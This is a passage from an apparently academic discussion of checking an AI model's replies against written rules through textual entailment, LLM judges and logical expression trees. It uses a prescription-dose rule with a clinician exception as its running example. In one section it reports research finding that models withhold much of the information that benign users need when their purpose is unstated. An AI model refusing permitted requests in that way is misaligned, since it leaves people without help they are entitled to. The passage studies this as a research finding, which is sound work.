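Restating "Doctors usually start people like you on 20 milligrams" as "The assistant suggested that the user start on 20 mg" makes clear what the assistant did, but not whether it broke the dose rule. The rule makes an exception if the operator has said that the user is a clinician, and a checker can't learn what the operator wrote from any restatement of the reply. Whether Premise 3 holds, that the text supplied settles the matter, therefore depends on what the checker receives besides the reply.

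### Facts outside the response

Whether a reply breaks a rule can depend on the earlier conversation as much as on the operator's instructions. Suppose a user asks, "Should I take 10 mg of lisinopril or 20?" and the assistant answers, "The second one." The reply doesn't mention a medicine or an amount, but it recommends a dose. If the user had asked which of two articles to read first, the same answer would be harmless.

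Whether a reply complies with a rule can also depend on facts about the world. If a rule forbids recommending doses of prescription medicines, a reply recommending a dose of one stops breaking the rule once a regulator lets pharmacies sell that medicine without a prescription, even though the wording of the rule and the reply is the same.

The dose rule depends on what the operator has said about the user, so it applies the same way if the user types "I'm a nurse". Other rules, especially those against harmful advice, depend on who the user actually is. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money. An LLM judge then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a specific person described in a profile written by a professional. The answers scored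 about 5 ("safe") for the generic user, but the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for people with several problems at once, such as illness, debt and isolation. The size of the drop may depend on the judge, since Kempermann and colleagues didn't check its scores against human ones, but all three models showed a drop on both subjects.

People's judgments also change with context. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 450 harmful-looking requests with a safe and an unsafe context. The context strongly affected whether people found the request acceptable (p < 0.0001). According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, about 21 crowdworkers labelled each of the 900 combinations, and seven language models matched the majority label between 78% (GPT-4o) and 89% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the time. So models can use context when they have it, but even the best one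 differed from the majority in 11% of cases. *CASE-Bench* covers requests, not responses, so it supports only the general point that context can reverse a verdict.

A checker cannot justify different verdicts on two cases if its input omits the fact that distinguishes them. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of tasks for AI agents that differ only in one permission field. The models handled both tasks correctly in 5.8% of pairs when the field was left out and in 49% when it was included.

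### Adding the context to the premise

The obvious fix is to put the context in the premise: "The user asked … The assistant replied … The operator's instructions were …" This mostly works for the dose rule, and a company that runs its own assistant has all three texts. But it also shows a difference between logical entailment and ordinary judgments about rules.

Logical entailment has to hold in every possible world in which the starting statements are true, and adding a statement can only rule out some of those worlds. The conclusion was true in all of them, so it remains true in the ones that are left. With Γ for the statements, φ for the conclusion, ψ for the addition and ⊨ for "entails", this gives:

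If Γ ⊨ φ, then Γ ∪ {ψ} ⊨ φ.

Logicians call this property monotonicity. It means that new information can add conclusions but never remove one.

Verdicts on rules, by contrast, appear to change when context is added. A reviewer who finds the lisinopril reply in a chat log will probably call it a violation, but will withdraw that verdict after learning that the operator has said all users are hospital doctors.

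The log never logically entailed the violation, so this isn't a counterexample to monotonicity. The log was consistent with the operator having said that the users were doctors, and the reviewer assumed that the operator hadn't. This was a default assumption, which people hold until they learn of an exception.

A company can remove this particular default with a closed-world assumption, by writing "The operator's *complete* instructions were …" in the premise. If somebody later finds another page of instructions, the premise was false, but the inference from it was still valid. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a similar device in 1990. "Tweety is a bird" doesn't logically entail that Tweety flies, since Tweety may be a penguin. But Levesque's logic has an operator meaning "all I know is…", and "All I know is that Tweety is a bird" supports the conclusion that Tweety flies.

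The device works for finite records, such as a conversation or a set of instructions, but not for facts about the world. Nobody can list every fact that might affect whether a medicine needs a prescription for a given user, country and date, so a checker has to rely on some defaults.

### Inferences that new facts can overturn

Textual entailment can handle defaults because it only requires that a typical reader would find the hypothesis most likely true. A hypothesis that is most likely true given one text may become unlikely when more text is added. Philosophers call an inference *defeasible* if new information can overturn it.

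*Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) turned defeasible inference into a task for NLI models by adding a third text, an update, to the premise and hypothesis. An update is a *strengthener* if learning it would make a person think the hypothesis more likely, and a *weakener* if it would make them think it less likely. In one example, the premise is that two men and a dog are standing among green hills, and the hypothesis is that the men are farmers. "The dog is a sheep dog" strengthens the hypothesis, and "The men are studying a tour map" weakens it.

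Crowdworkers wrote updates for about 10,000 pairs from SNLI, 24,000 pairs about everyday events and their likely causes or effects, and 10,000 statements of social norms. For each norm, which had no premise, workers completed the phrases "especially if…" and "unless…". The "unless…" phrase has the same form as the clinician clause. One of the trained models produced a similar exception: pointing out somebody's weight problem is rude, unless you are a nutritionist.

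The table shows how often RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of the model that Chakrabarty and colleagues used, correctly classified an update as a weakener or a strengthener. Always giving the more common answer would be correct between 50% and 52% of the time.

| Source | All texts (%) | Without the premise (%) | Update alone (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 81.6 | 79.7 | 65.1 | 83.6 |
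| Everyday events | 78.3 | 77.7 | 65.2 | 78.2 |
| Social norms | 86.2 | (no premise) | 71.6 | 87.6 |

The model nearly matched people, so the entailment format doesn't prevent a model from learning whether a new fact strengthens or weakens a conclusion. But it scored almost as well without the premise, and well above chance with only the update. Rudinger and colleagues attribute the update-only result to the crowdworkers' wording habits. They also note that an update is sometimes sufficient by itself. For example, once you know that Tweety is a penguin, you don't need the premise that Tweety is a bird.

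A checker that learns to associate "doctors" with "no violation" can miss violations. The lisinopril reply is allowed when the context is "Our users are hospital doctors" but not when it is "Our users are patients of hospital doctors", and such a checker would approve the reply in both cases.

Producing exceptions was harder than recognising them. People accepted 62% to 68% of the updates written by the best model, GPT2-XL, compared with 78% to 87% of those written by people. For between a third and a half of the inputs, GPT2-XL offered the same sentence as both a weakener and a strengthener. GPT2-XL is very old, and current models would surely do better. A company might now use one to suggest exceptions that the writers of a rule overlooked.

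These results support premise 3 less than they seem to, because the task differs from rule checking. A weakener only has to lower the probability of the hypothesis, and a drop from 0.95 to 0.85 leaves the verdict the same. The crowdworkers also wrote every update to have an effect, whereas most of what an operator writes has no bearing on any given rule. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) also points out that nobody told the crowdworkers which part of the hypothesis to target, so an update may affect only one part of it. In its example, the update "the people are toddlers" weakens the inference that people sitting round a table are in a work meeting.

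More fundamentally, the tour map is only evidence about whether the men are farmers, and they might be farmers on holiday. The operator's statement is the condition that the rule names, rather than evidence of compliance, so there is no violation even if the statement is false and the user is a plumber. A model trained to weigh evidence could easily treat the statement as one consideration among several and still flag the reply because the dose looks dangerous.

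An exception can itself have an exception. In *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, a reasoner concludes that an object is red because it looks red. The object later looks blue, which suggests that it has changed colour. But the reasoner knows that it is now wearing blue-tinted glasses, so the first conclusion stands again. Similarly, an operator might write that all users are doctors and add, three paragraphs later, that the public can use the demonstration page, so a reply on that page breaks the rule after all. *DERELAB* (2026) tests language models by giving them facts one at a time, each of which may overturn a conclusion, restore it, support it or leave it unchanged. Including facts that change nothing brings the test closer to rule checking, because a good reasoner also has to ignore what is irrelevant.

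### Choosing the context and reporting what is missing

Someone has to decide which facts go into the premise. The dose rule mentions only one source, the operator's instructions, but whether a drug is a "prescription medicine" depends on the user's country and the date. A checker that retrieves only what the rule mentions will therefore miss facts needed to apply it.

Users can't be relied on to supply the relevant facts about themselves. Kempermann and colleagues asked professionals to rank 14 facts about a person by how much they mattered for safe advice, and asked regular users of AI models which ones they would be likely to mention. They then included up to five of these facts in each question. Choosing facts by either ranking didn't fully close the gap between the scores for a generic user and those for a particular person, so even five facts selected by professionals left out something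 that affected the judge's score.

Including all the context isn't a good solution either. *What the LLM Should Not Say* (2026) tested an assistant for a device that records brain activity. The fullest context gave the highest accuracy but not the highest rate of safe responses, though the difference was marginal. The paper suggests that irrelevant cases may distract a model and that extra warnings may make it refuse too often.

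Whether one fact is relevant can also depend on other facts in the context. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) describes training data that pairs each of two photos of a lifting sling with each of two requests, one to lift a load and one to give a lesson without a load. The request changes the risk label only for the photo that shows damage. A company that tested each piece of context separately might conclude from the photo without damage that the request didn't matter.

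When a necessary fact is missing, the checker should name it. Suppose an outside auditor has the chat logs but not the operator's instructions. "This breaks the rule unless the operator has said the user is a clinician" is much more useful than the label "neutral", because the auditor then knows what to ask for. *What the LLM Should Not Say* likewise recommends showing which parts of the context were missing, since an answer based on incomplete material can look as confident as any other.

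A guard that has to act immediately can't wait for the auditor, so the company must choose a default. If the default is to assume the worst, users with harmless purposes get less help. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models harmful-looking requests from such users. The models supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of the information the users needed. When the request included the purpose, this rose to between 25.1% and 72.1%. The models had withheld much of what they knew because they didn't know the user's purpose. Clarifying the purpose during the conversation also helped, far more than merely objecting to a refusal. Asking the user is therefore often better than guessing, but it doesn't help with the dose rule, because nothing the user says can establish its exception, which depends on the operator.

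Compliance with some rules cannot be checked from a conversation alone, however long it is. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including AI companies' specifications, financial regulations and transparency laws. They used three language models to classify whether an assistant could comply with or break each obligation in a single response or action. By majority vote, it could for only 48.8% of them. The share was 68.0% for the AI companies' own specifications but 25.4% for financial conduct rules. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires companies to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. That duty falls on the company, although a reply may provide evidence about the design.

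### Vehicles in the park

The problems so far have all been about missing facts. But a reviewer who knows every fact about an exchange may still be unable to tell whether it breaks the rule, because the rule itself is unclear.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in 1958, in a passage reproduced on Harvard's *Legal Theory* page. A rule against taking a vehicle into a public park plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart said that a general word has "a core of settled meaning" surrounded by "a penumbra of debatable cases". Philosophers of law call this feature of rules open texture.

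"Recommend a dose" also has a core of clear cases and a penumbra of debatable ones. "Take 10 mg of lisinopril once a day" is in the core. "Stay on whatever your doctor gave you" is debatable, and so is "Never take more than 80 mg a day", which states a limit and might be a sensible warning. Two reviewers could read the whole conversation, the operator's instructions and a pharmacology textbook, and still disagree about whether stating a limit counts as recommending a dose.

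Hart's example leads to an argument against the same-relation claim. To infer that the reply about 80 mg breaks the rule, we need three statements:

1. The assistant must not recommend a dose.
2. Stating a maximum dose is recommending a dose.
3. The assistant stated a maximum dose.

To derive a verdict from a rule and a conversation, we also need a premise about whether the rule's terms cover what happened. Nothing supplies that premise, so whoever adds it is deciding what the rule will mean from now on. *Finding Wittgenstein*, a law review article, explains that vague rules can't serve as premises in a classical syllogism, since the words "no vehicles in the park" don't settle whether bicycles are covered. It quotes Hart's remark that somebody who applies a rule must at some point make a decision "which is not dictated to him".

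For cases near the core of a rule, a checker can judge textual entailment by what most readers would infer, without a syllogism. If most readers would take a stated maximum as a recommendation, then the reply entails one, and the checker needs no ruling from anybody. But in the middle of the penumbra readers are divided, so there is no typical reading to rely on. Even a clear majority shows only how people use the word "recommend", and the company may want its rule to be stricter or looser than ordinary usage.

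The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought Hart gave too much weight to plain meaning. He imagined citizens wanting to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but few people would say the rule forbids the memorial. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller used the example to argue that a rule's language can never determine an outcome by itself.

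The dose rule has cases like Fuller's truck. Suppose a user misreads a label and is about to swallow 100 mg, and the assistant writes, "Stop. Your label says 10 mg, so take 10 mg." The assistant has explicitly recommended a dose of a prescription medicine, but it has also served the rule's presumable purpose, which was to keep people from taking the wrong amount. If Fuller is right, the premise must include the rule's purpose in every case, even the easy ones.

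This seems too strong. A review on the legal website Jotwell reports that Schauer does not declare a winner but agrees with Hart's basic point that rules often have a plain core, which people can apply without such considerations. Nearly all violations of the dose rule probably fall within that core. In a later paper, *On the Open Texture of Law* (2011), Schauer rejects Hart's further claim that open texture makes legal rules *necessarily* defeasible. If he is right, a company can decide that its rule has only the written exceptions, and accept that the checker will occasionally flag a reply like the one about the label.

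Hart's critics have another answer, which matters more for the reduction. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, Hart wanted judges to settle unclear cases by "sensible considerations". The critics reply that these considerations are themselves part of the law. On that view, the verdict on the 80 mg reply could follow from the rule if "the rule" includes its purpose and everything else a sensible judge would consult. But then the checker needs all of that in the premise, and the one-sentence dose rule doesn't contain it.

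### Disagreement among judges with the same facts

Hart's argument would matter little in practice if unclear cases were rare or if judges resolved them in the same way. Several experiments have tested this by giving language models the same rule and response.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three LLM judges the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, a long document setting out how OpenAI's models should behave, and had them label 5,000 responses as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed between 67.5% and 76.8% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

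Zhang and colleagues read the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the document, not from oversights. In one case, a user asked for a bank's method of assessing loans, and the assistant gave a simplified teaching example. Claude judged this compliant, but the o3 judge called it financial advice without the required disclaimer. In another, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The o3 judge accepted the reply because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude held that omitting established theories was itself inaccurate. More facts about the bank or the family would not have resolved either dispute.

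These figures probably overstate disagreement in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues generated the scenarios to force a choice between two values. But *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) found plenty of disagreement on real conversations too. The researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published principles for Claude and asked five open-weight models whether responses complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule requiring the response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", that share was over 85%. This rule is much vaguer than the dose rule, and it is unclear what it requires of a reply about spreadsheets, for example.

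Judges agree much more on concrete criteria. *SLR-Eval* (2026) used language models to check nearly 40,000 combinations of a response and a criterion in software design, and kappa across nine judgments was 0.836. A single model and a human reviewer agreed about as often as two human reviewers did, roughly 90% of the time. The tasks and models differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the rules and not from a general unreliability of LLM judges.

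Some of the variation in compliance scores does come from the judges. *SpecEval* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 was consistently stricter than Gemini 2.0 Flash on three companies' specifications, and that both slightly favoured their own outputs under their own company's specification. When Rhodes and Singer scored the same stored responses with three judges, one model's compliance score varied by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. A company can therefore use an LLM judge to compare how well two assistants follow its rules, but should be wary of announcing that its assistant complies 85% of the time.

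### Writing the interpretation down

The best reply to Hart's argument is that the company has to make each decision about a rule only once. It can decide that stating a maximum dose counts as recommending one, and add that decision to the premise or build it into the violation hypothesis. This supplies the missing second statement, so the verdict on the 80 mg reply follows by ordinary inference.

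I think this reply succeeds for any case that the company has foreseen.

Adding interpretations to the premise has a limit, because every interpretation contains general words that need interpreting too. If a rule is interpreted to cover "stating a maximum", somebody still has to decide whether "Most people never need more than 40 mg" states one. Each addition leaves fewer unclear cases but doesn't eliminate them, and the premise accumulates rulings alongside the facts of the case. People still have to make those rulings before an entailment check can apply them.

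Some disputed cases can be settled by a missing fact, such as what the operator wrote, and the checker should fetch it. If reviewers still disagree when they have all the facts, the company needs to decide how the rule applies and add a sentence to the rule that says so. Zhang and colleagues recommend using disagreement among LLM judges in this way, to find the passages of a specification that need clearer definitions or more examples.

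He and colleagues tried two remedies borrowed from law. The first leaves the rule unchanged and tells the judges how to read it, for example narrowly by its exact words or broadly by its purpose. Without such guidance, all five models tended to read rules broadly, though this varied from rule to rule. Guidance generally made the models agree more on the five most disputed rules, but some instructions helped with one rule and not with another.

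The second remedy is to rewrite the rule. In a study by He and colleagues, one language model proposed new wordings, and another judged conversations under each wording while following twelve different instructions for reading it. They measured disagreement by entropy, which for a yes-or-no verdict is 0 when all twelve readings agree, about 0.41 when one differs from the rest, and 1 when they split evenly. Across five rules, average entropy on new conversations ranged from 0.27 to 0.41 before rewriting and from 0.02 to 0.10 after.

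The improvement in agreement is large, but it doesn't show that the judgments are accurate, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the interpretation the rule's author intended. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version prohibits responses that "promote or condone" them. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet a lasagne recipe does nothing to discourage torture, so it breaks the first rule, if read literally, but complies with the second. The rewriting removed the disagreement by turning a requirement into a prohibition, which is probably what the rule's author wanted, although only the author could confirm that.

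## Rules with several conditions and exceptions

A clearly worded rule can still be hard to check if it has several parts. The dose rule has two, a prohibition and an exception, and many rules have more. According to premise 4, one sentence can test all the parts together. The first evidence against this came from tax law.

### Tax statutes

*A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) introduced SARA, a dataset based on nine sections of the US federal tax code. In a typical problem, the statutes and a description of someone's circumstances jointly form the premise, and the task is to decide whether a statement follows, such as that one person counts as another's dependant.

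Holzenberger and colleagues point out that a law states much of the necessary information exactly once, whereas language models learn mostly from patterns that recur across many texts. Similarly, a model may have been trained on thousands of discussions between doctors about doses, but only the dose rule states that its exception depends on what the operator has said.

BERT and a version of it adapted to legal text performed poorly on SARA, according to the summary in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025). A solver written in Prolog, a programming language for logical deduction, got everything right. But people had edited the statutes to remove ambiguity and then translated every statute and case into Prolog by hand, as *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) explains. BERT had to interpret the text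 as well as apply the rules. The solver's perfect score therefore shows only that the deduction is easy once people have done the interpretation.

Newer models score far higher on SARA. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 91.79% on its entailment problems for DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Some of that score may come from memorization, because SARA has been public since 2020. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested for this by asking models to pick out original SARA problems from among close paraphrases, and they conclude that familiarity with the dataset inflates scores. They also changed numbers in the statutes and the cases, and language models handled the changes less well than a hybrid system, in which a model translates only the case into Prolog and a solver works out the answer. The hybrid again relied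 on statutes that people had translated.

So premise 4 failed for the small models of 2020 and nearly holds for large reasoning models on unambiguous statutes. But a model that reasons in writing may be splitting the rule into parts before it answers.

### Several questions in place of one verdict

Saeidi and colleagues split each government policy into yes-or-no questions about a person's circumstances and joined the questions in an expression tree, a formula that combines the answers with AND, OR and NOT. A RoBERTa model answers the questions, and the formula gives the verdict. For comparison, they also trained RoBERTa to apply the whole policy in one step, as an entailment problem.

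The test set had 133 policies, none of which the models had seen in training, and 1,099 descriptions of people's circumstances. Each policy had one to nine questions, with an average of 2.3. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three verdicts ("yes", "no" and "not enough information").

| Training data | Whole policy as entailment | Questions joined by a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Other government policies | 0.44 | 0.69 |
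| General datasets only | 0.37 | 0.59 |

In the second row, the entailment model was trained on SNLI and the question-answering model on BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Splitting also needed less training data. It reached 0.60 with 500 training examples about government policies, while whole-policy entailment reached 0.40 with more than 1,000.

However, people wrote the trees, so the tree model was given the conditions that mattered and how they fitted together, while the entailment model had to work both out from the policy's text. The 25-point gap therefore reflects the value of a human reading of the policy as well as the value of splitting. The number of conditions also explains less of the gap than one might expect. Accuracy was lower for policies with more questions, but the correlation was weak for whole-policy entailment (−0.17) and only slightly weaker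 for the trees (−0.12).

Saeidi and colleagues also tried the two methods with people. Two volunteers judged 50 policies, each paired with one description of somebody's circumstances. Their agreement was poor when they gave an overall verdict (kappa of 0.38) and higher on the individual questions (0.49). When the tree computed verdicts from their answers, agreement rose to 0.70, because many of their disagreements were about questions that didn't affect the outcome.

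Answering the questions was also faster, averaging 27 seconds compared with 39 for an overall verdict. Writing a tree took about 113 seconds, so saving 12 seconds per case makes up for that time after about ten cases. For a company checking thousands of replies against one rule, the time spent writing the tree would be negligible.

However, both volunteers' answers went through the same tree, so a mistake in the tree would have given them the same wrong verdict. Part of the improvement came from somebody having already decided what the policy meant.

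### The dose rule as a tree

The dose rule needs two atomic conditions, which are conditions that the checker answers separately:

- D: The assistant recommended a dose of a prescription medicine.
- C: The operator has said that the user is a clinician.

The tree is then:

violation = D AND NOT C

Each condition can have the answer "yes", "no" or "not enough information". To evaluate the tree, we write these as 1, 0 and ½. AND takes the smaller of two values, OR takes the larger, and NOT subtracts a value from 1. The ½ marks an unknown answer, not a probability. For example, if the assistant recommended a dose but the operator's instructions are missing, D is 1 and C is ½. NOT C is then also ½, so D AND NOT C is ½ and the verdict is unknown.

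| D: dose recommended? | C: clinician confirmed? | Violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Not enough information | Not enough information |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No |
| No | Not enough information | No |
| Not enough information | Yes | No |
| Not enough information | No | Not enough information |
| Not enough information | Not enough information | Not enough information |

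Five of the nine rows have at least one unknown answer, but in two of those five the verdict is still clear. If the assistant recommended no dose, the reply complies whatever the operator said. An auditor who has only the chat logs can therefore clear every reply that recommends no dose and request the operator's instructions only for the rest. If the operator has confirmed that all users are clinicians, the checker doesn't need to examine the replies for this rule.

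The tree also affects which errors are common. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" to each condition, is right 90% of the time, and makes its errors independently. It catches a real violation only if both answers are right, which happens 81% of the time. A harmless reply in the general-purpose app causes a false alarm only if the model is wrong on D and right on C, which happens 9% of the time. In the doctors' app, a reply without a dose causes a false alarm only if both answers are wrong, which happens 1% of the time.

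Adding conditions with AND makes missed violations more common. With five such conditions, the same model would catch only 59% of violations. If an assistant can break a rule in any of several ways, the rule joins its conditions with OR, and adding more of them mostly adds false alarms. A company that splits a rule into conditions should therefore measure errors on the final verdict as well as on each condition.

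### Getting a machine to write the tree

A company with hundreds of rules might not want to write a tree for each by hand. Kotonya, Vlachos and colleagues (2022) tried to automate this for the same government policies in *Policy Compliance Detection via Expression Tree Inference*. Their system splits a policy into simple sentences, selects those that state a condition, and rewords them as questions. A language model then writes the formula one symbol at a time, while a small program blocks any symbol that would make the formula ungrammatical. For example, after "Q0 and", the model may write "not", an opening bracket or another question, but not "or".

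When the model received the human-written questions, 63% of its formulas were logically equivalent to the human ones, meaning they gave the same verdict for every combination of answers. But many policies are simple, and always choosing the most common tree with the right number of questions would have scored 47%. Human evaluators judged 88% of the trees correct, counting only the 96 trees whose generated questions matched the human ones.

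Verdict accuracy was only 0.47 when the system had to write both the questions and the tree, compared with 0.70 for human-written trees. Whole-policy entailment scored 0.44, so nearly all the benefit of splitting was lost.

Language models have improved a great deal since then. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) uses them to turn a company's policies into formulas for checking non-disclosure agreements, contracts that oblige somebody to keep information secret. (The guard model PolicyGuard-4B is unrelated.) For each guideline, a language model writes a formula and a true-or-false question for every atomic condition in it. Another part of the system tests the formula and questions on a passage that should break the guideline, and repairs them if they miss the violation. When a contract arrives, a language model answers the questions, and the logic solver Z3 computes the verdict.

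One guideline is meant to catch definitions of confidential information that are too broad. Simplified, its formula is:

violation = (W AND NOT M) OR (S AND NOT R) OR X

W means that the definition covers written information, and M that such information must carry a confidentiality mark. S means that the definition covers spoken information, and R that somebody must confirm it in writing. X means that the contract waives marking altogether. Like the dose rule, each bracket forbids something unless a safeguard or exception applies. X was not in the first version of the rule. A model in the system added it while generalising the wording, and a person ought to check additions like that.

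Malik and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on 95 guidelines and five real contracts, making 475 decisions. With GPT-4.1 answering the questions, it scored 73.7 on F1 for detecting violations. Four prompts that asked GPT-4.1 directly for a verdict scored between 42.2 and 42.9, mostly because they raised too many false alarms. PolicyGuard's 93.4% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "compliant" would score 86.5%, but the direct prompts scored only 73% to 76%.

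PolicyGuard was also more consistent. It got 92.1% of decisions right in all ten runs, whereas the direct prompts' accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points when only decisions that were right in all ten counted. The formula always gives the same verdict for the same answers, so any variation has to come from the answers.

Adding the system's clarified version of each rule to an ordinary prompt, without the formula, raised accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%, roughly half of the total improvement. Using a stronger model also narrows the gap. On 40 of the guidelines and four contracts, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved an F1 score of 65.4 using the original guidelines, while PolicyGuard achieved 70.8 running on the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. All these results come from a single company's policies, so they may not carry over to rules about an assistant's replies.

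### Rules that change other rules

The dose rule contains its own exception, but in many rulebooks one rule changes the effect of another. *SafePyramid* has 1,000 conversations, each with a policy at three levels of difficulty. A guard must list exactly the rules the assistant broke. At the lowest level, no rule affects another. The middle level adds rules that waive or tighten others. The top level expresses such rules in the vocabulary of an invented regulatory framework, which the guard must learn from the text.

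In one conversation, the founder of a start-up asks how to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking for consent each time, and the assistant outlines the steps. Taken alone, Rule 17 forbids this, because it bars explaining how to collect sensitive voice data automatically without user prompts. At the middle level, Rule 18 waives Rule 17 if the user says that children are involved and the assistant acknowledges the risk, but it then requires the assistant to describe a way to verify parental consent. The founder mentions children, and the assistant advises consulting experts on child data protection but doesn't describe a way to verify consent. The correct answer is that the assistant broke Rule 18 but not Rule 17, which nobody could work out from the text of Rule 17 alone.

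The table shows how often two models listed exactly the right rules. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B is a policy-conditioned guard from OpenAI.

| Level | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5, whole policy (%) | GPT-5.5, one rule at a time (%) | Safeguard, whole policy (%) | Safeguard, one rule at a time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rules | 16.1 | 54.0 | 47.8 | 38.6 | 46.5 |
| Dependent rules | 28.7 | 35.3 | 51.5 | 2.0 | 42.3 |
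| New frameworks | 33.0 | 12.9 | 12.1 | 0.2 | 8.0 |

GPT-5.5's fall from 54.0% to 35.3% looks like evidence that dependent rules are harder, but the policies also got longer. If its errors were independent and equally common for every rule, the extra rules alone would have lowered its score to about 33%. The same calculation predicts 18% for Safeguard, which scored 2.0%, so the dependent policies did cause that model much more trouble. With new frameworks, GPT-5.5 should have scored about 28% and actually scored 12.9%. (Word counts can also predict the benchmark's labels, which makes any conclusion about how well these models read rules less certain.)

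At the middle level, most models made more errors on exception rules than on any other kind, often because they applied an exception after finding a phrase that matched only part of its condition. At the top level, GPT-5.5 often reported that the assistant had broken a tightening rule when it should have reported the rule being tightened. The rate of these false alarms per case rose from 2% at the middle level to 26% at the top.

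Safeguard did much better on dependent rules when it judged one rule at a time. But in that test, the benchmark supplied the relevant parts of the policy for each rule. A company would have to find those parts itself, just as someone has to write an expression tree.

Splitting a check into more questions can also make it less accurate. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*, tested 225 requests against nine policies. The model gpt-oss-120B judged 55.11% of requests correctly when it received all nine policies in one prompt, but only 27.56% when it judged each policy separately. Each policy was already a simple prohibition, so separating them made none of them simpler and gave the model nine chances to wrongly flag a request. Neither method did well, since calling every request compliant would have scored about 53%.

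### What is left for entailment

Premise 4 is therefore unreliable, especially for the small models that can test entailment with little compute. But a weaker form of the reduction could still work, in which entailment is tested for each atomic condition and the results are then combined logically into a verdict.

For the dose rule, the checker would test "The assistant recommended a dose of a prescription medicine" against a report of the exchange, and "The operator has said that the user is a clinician" against the operator's instructions. Both hypotheses are short and affirmative. The tree applies the NOT, so the NLI model doesn't have to infer an absence, provided that the checker has the complete instructions and treats any result other than entailment as "no".

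The evidence for this arrangement is mostly indirect, because Saeidi and colleagues used a question-answering model and Malik and colleagues used general language models, rather than NLI models. The difference in format is small, since "Did the assistant recommend a dose?" is a hypothesis reworded as a question. Goldzycher and Schneider's target filter is more direct evidence because it used an ordinary NLI model.

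A condition can still be hard to check after the rule is split. "Doctors usually start people like you on 20 milligrams" is as hard to classify under D as it was under the whole rule. But the company can now see that the difficulty is with "recommended", not the exception, and can use a larger model for that condition alone.

Combining conditions also creates a problem for the same-relation claim, because two statements can each be "most likely true" when their combination is not. Suppose a reader is 70% sure that the reply recommended a dose and, independently, 70% sure that the operator had not confirmed that the user is a clinician. Each statement passes the test separately, so the tree returns a violation. But the probability that both are true is 49%, so the reader should not infer the full violation hypothesis.

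The gap widens as the number of conditions grows. If a reader is 85% sure of each of five independent conditions, the probability that all five hold is about 44%. A company can reduce the problem by requiring near-certainty for each condition. It could also multiply the probabilities, but an NLI model's scores are too unreliable for the result to mean much. For the dose rule the problem is minor, because a company that has the operator's complete instructions can usually be almost certain about C.

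### Where splitting goes wrong

Saeidi and colleagues assume that a checker can answer the questions independently, but they admit that this isn't always possible, because one question may need to follow up on another. The dose rule shows how this can fail if D is split further, into "The assistant recommended a dose of a medicine" and "The assistant mentioned a prescription medicine". Suppose the assistant writes, "Take 200 mg of ibuprofen for the headache, and ask your doctor about the lisinopril." Both conditions are true, but D is false, because the assistant recommended a dose only of ibuprofen, which people can buy without a prescription.

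The formula is wrong because both conditions have to be about the same medicine, and AND can't express that. Predicate logic can, with a formula meaning "there is some medicine *x* such that the assistant recommended a dose of *x*, and *x* needs a prescription". Kotonya and colleagues suggest predicate logic as future work. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that PolicyGuard keeps no shared record of the parties and obligations in a contract, so it can't guarantee that it treats them consistently across rules. The simplest solution for the dose rule is to stop splitting at D, or to ask about each medicine separately.

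A different problem arises if a condition appears twice in a tree. Suppose a rule requires the assistant to refer adults to a pharmacist and children to a paediatrician. With A for "the patient is an adult", P for a referral to a pharmacist and K for a referral to a paediatrician, the tree is:

violation = (A AND NOT P) OR (NOT A AND NOT K)

If the assistant doesn't refer the patient to anyone and the patient's age is unknown, each bracket has the value ½, so the verdict is "not enough information". But the assistant has broken the rule whatever the patient's age. The checker can detect this by evaluating the tree once with A as "yes" and once with A as "no", because both evaluations give the same verdict. Kotonya and colleagues' tree generator could not produce this formula, because the generator uses each question exactly once.

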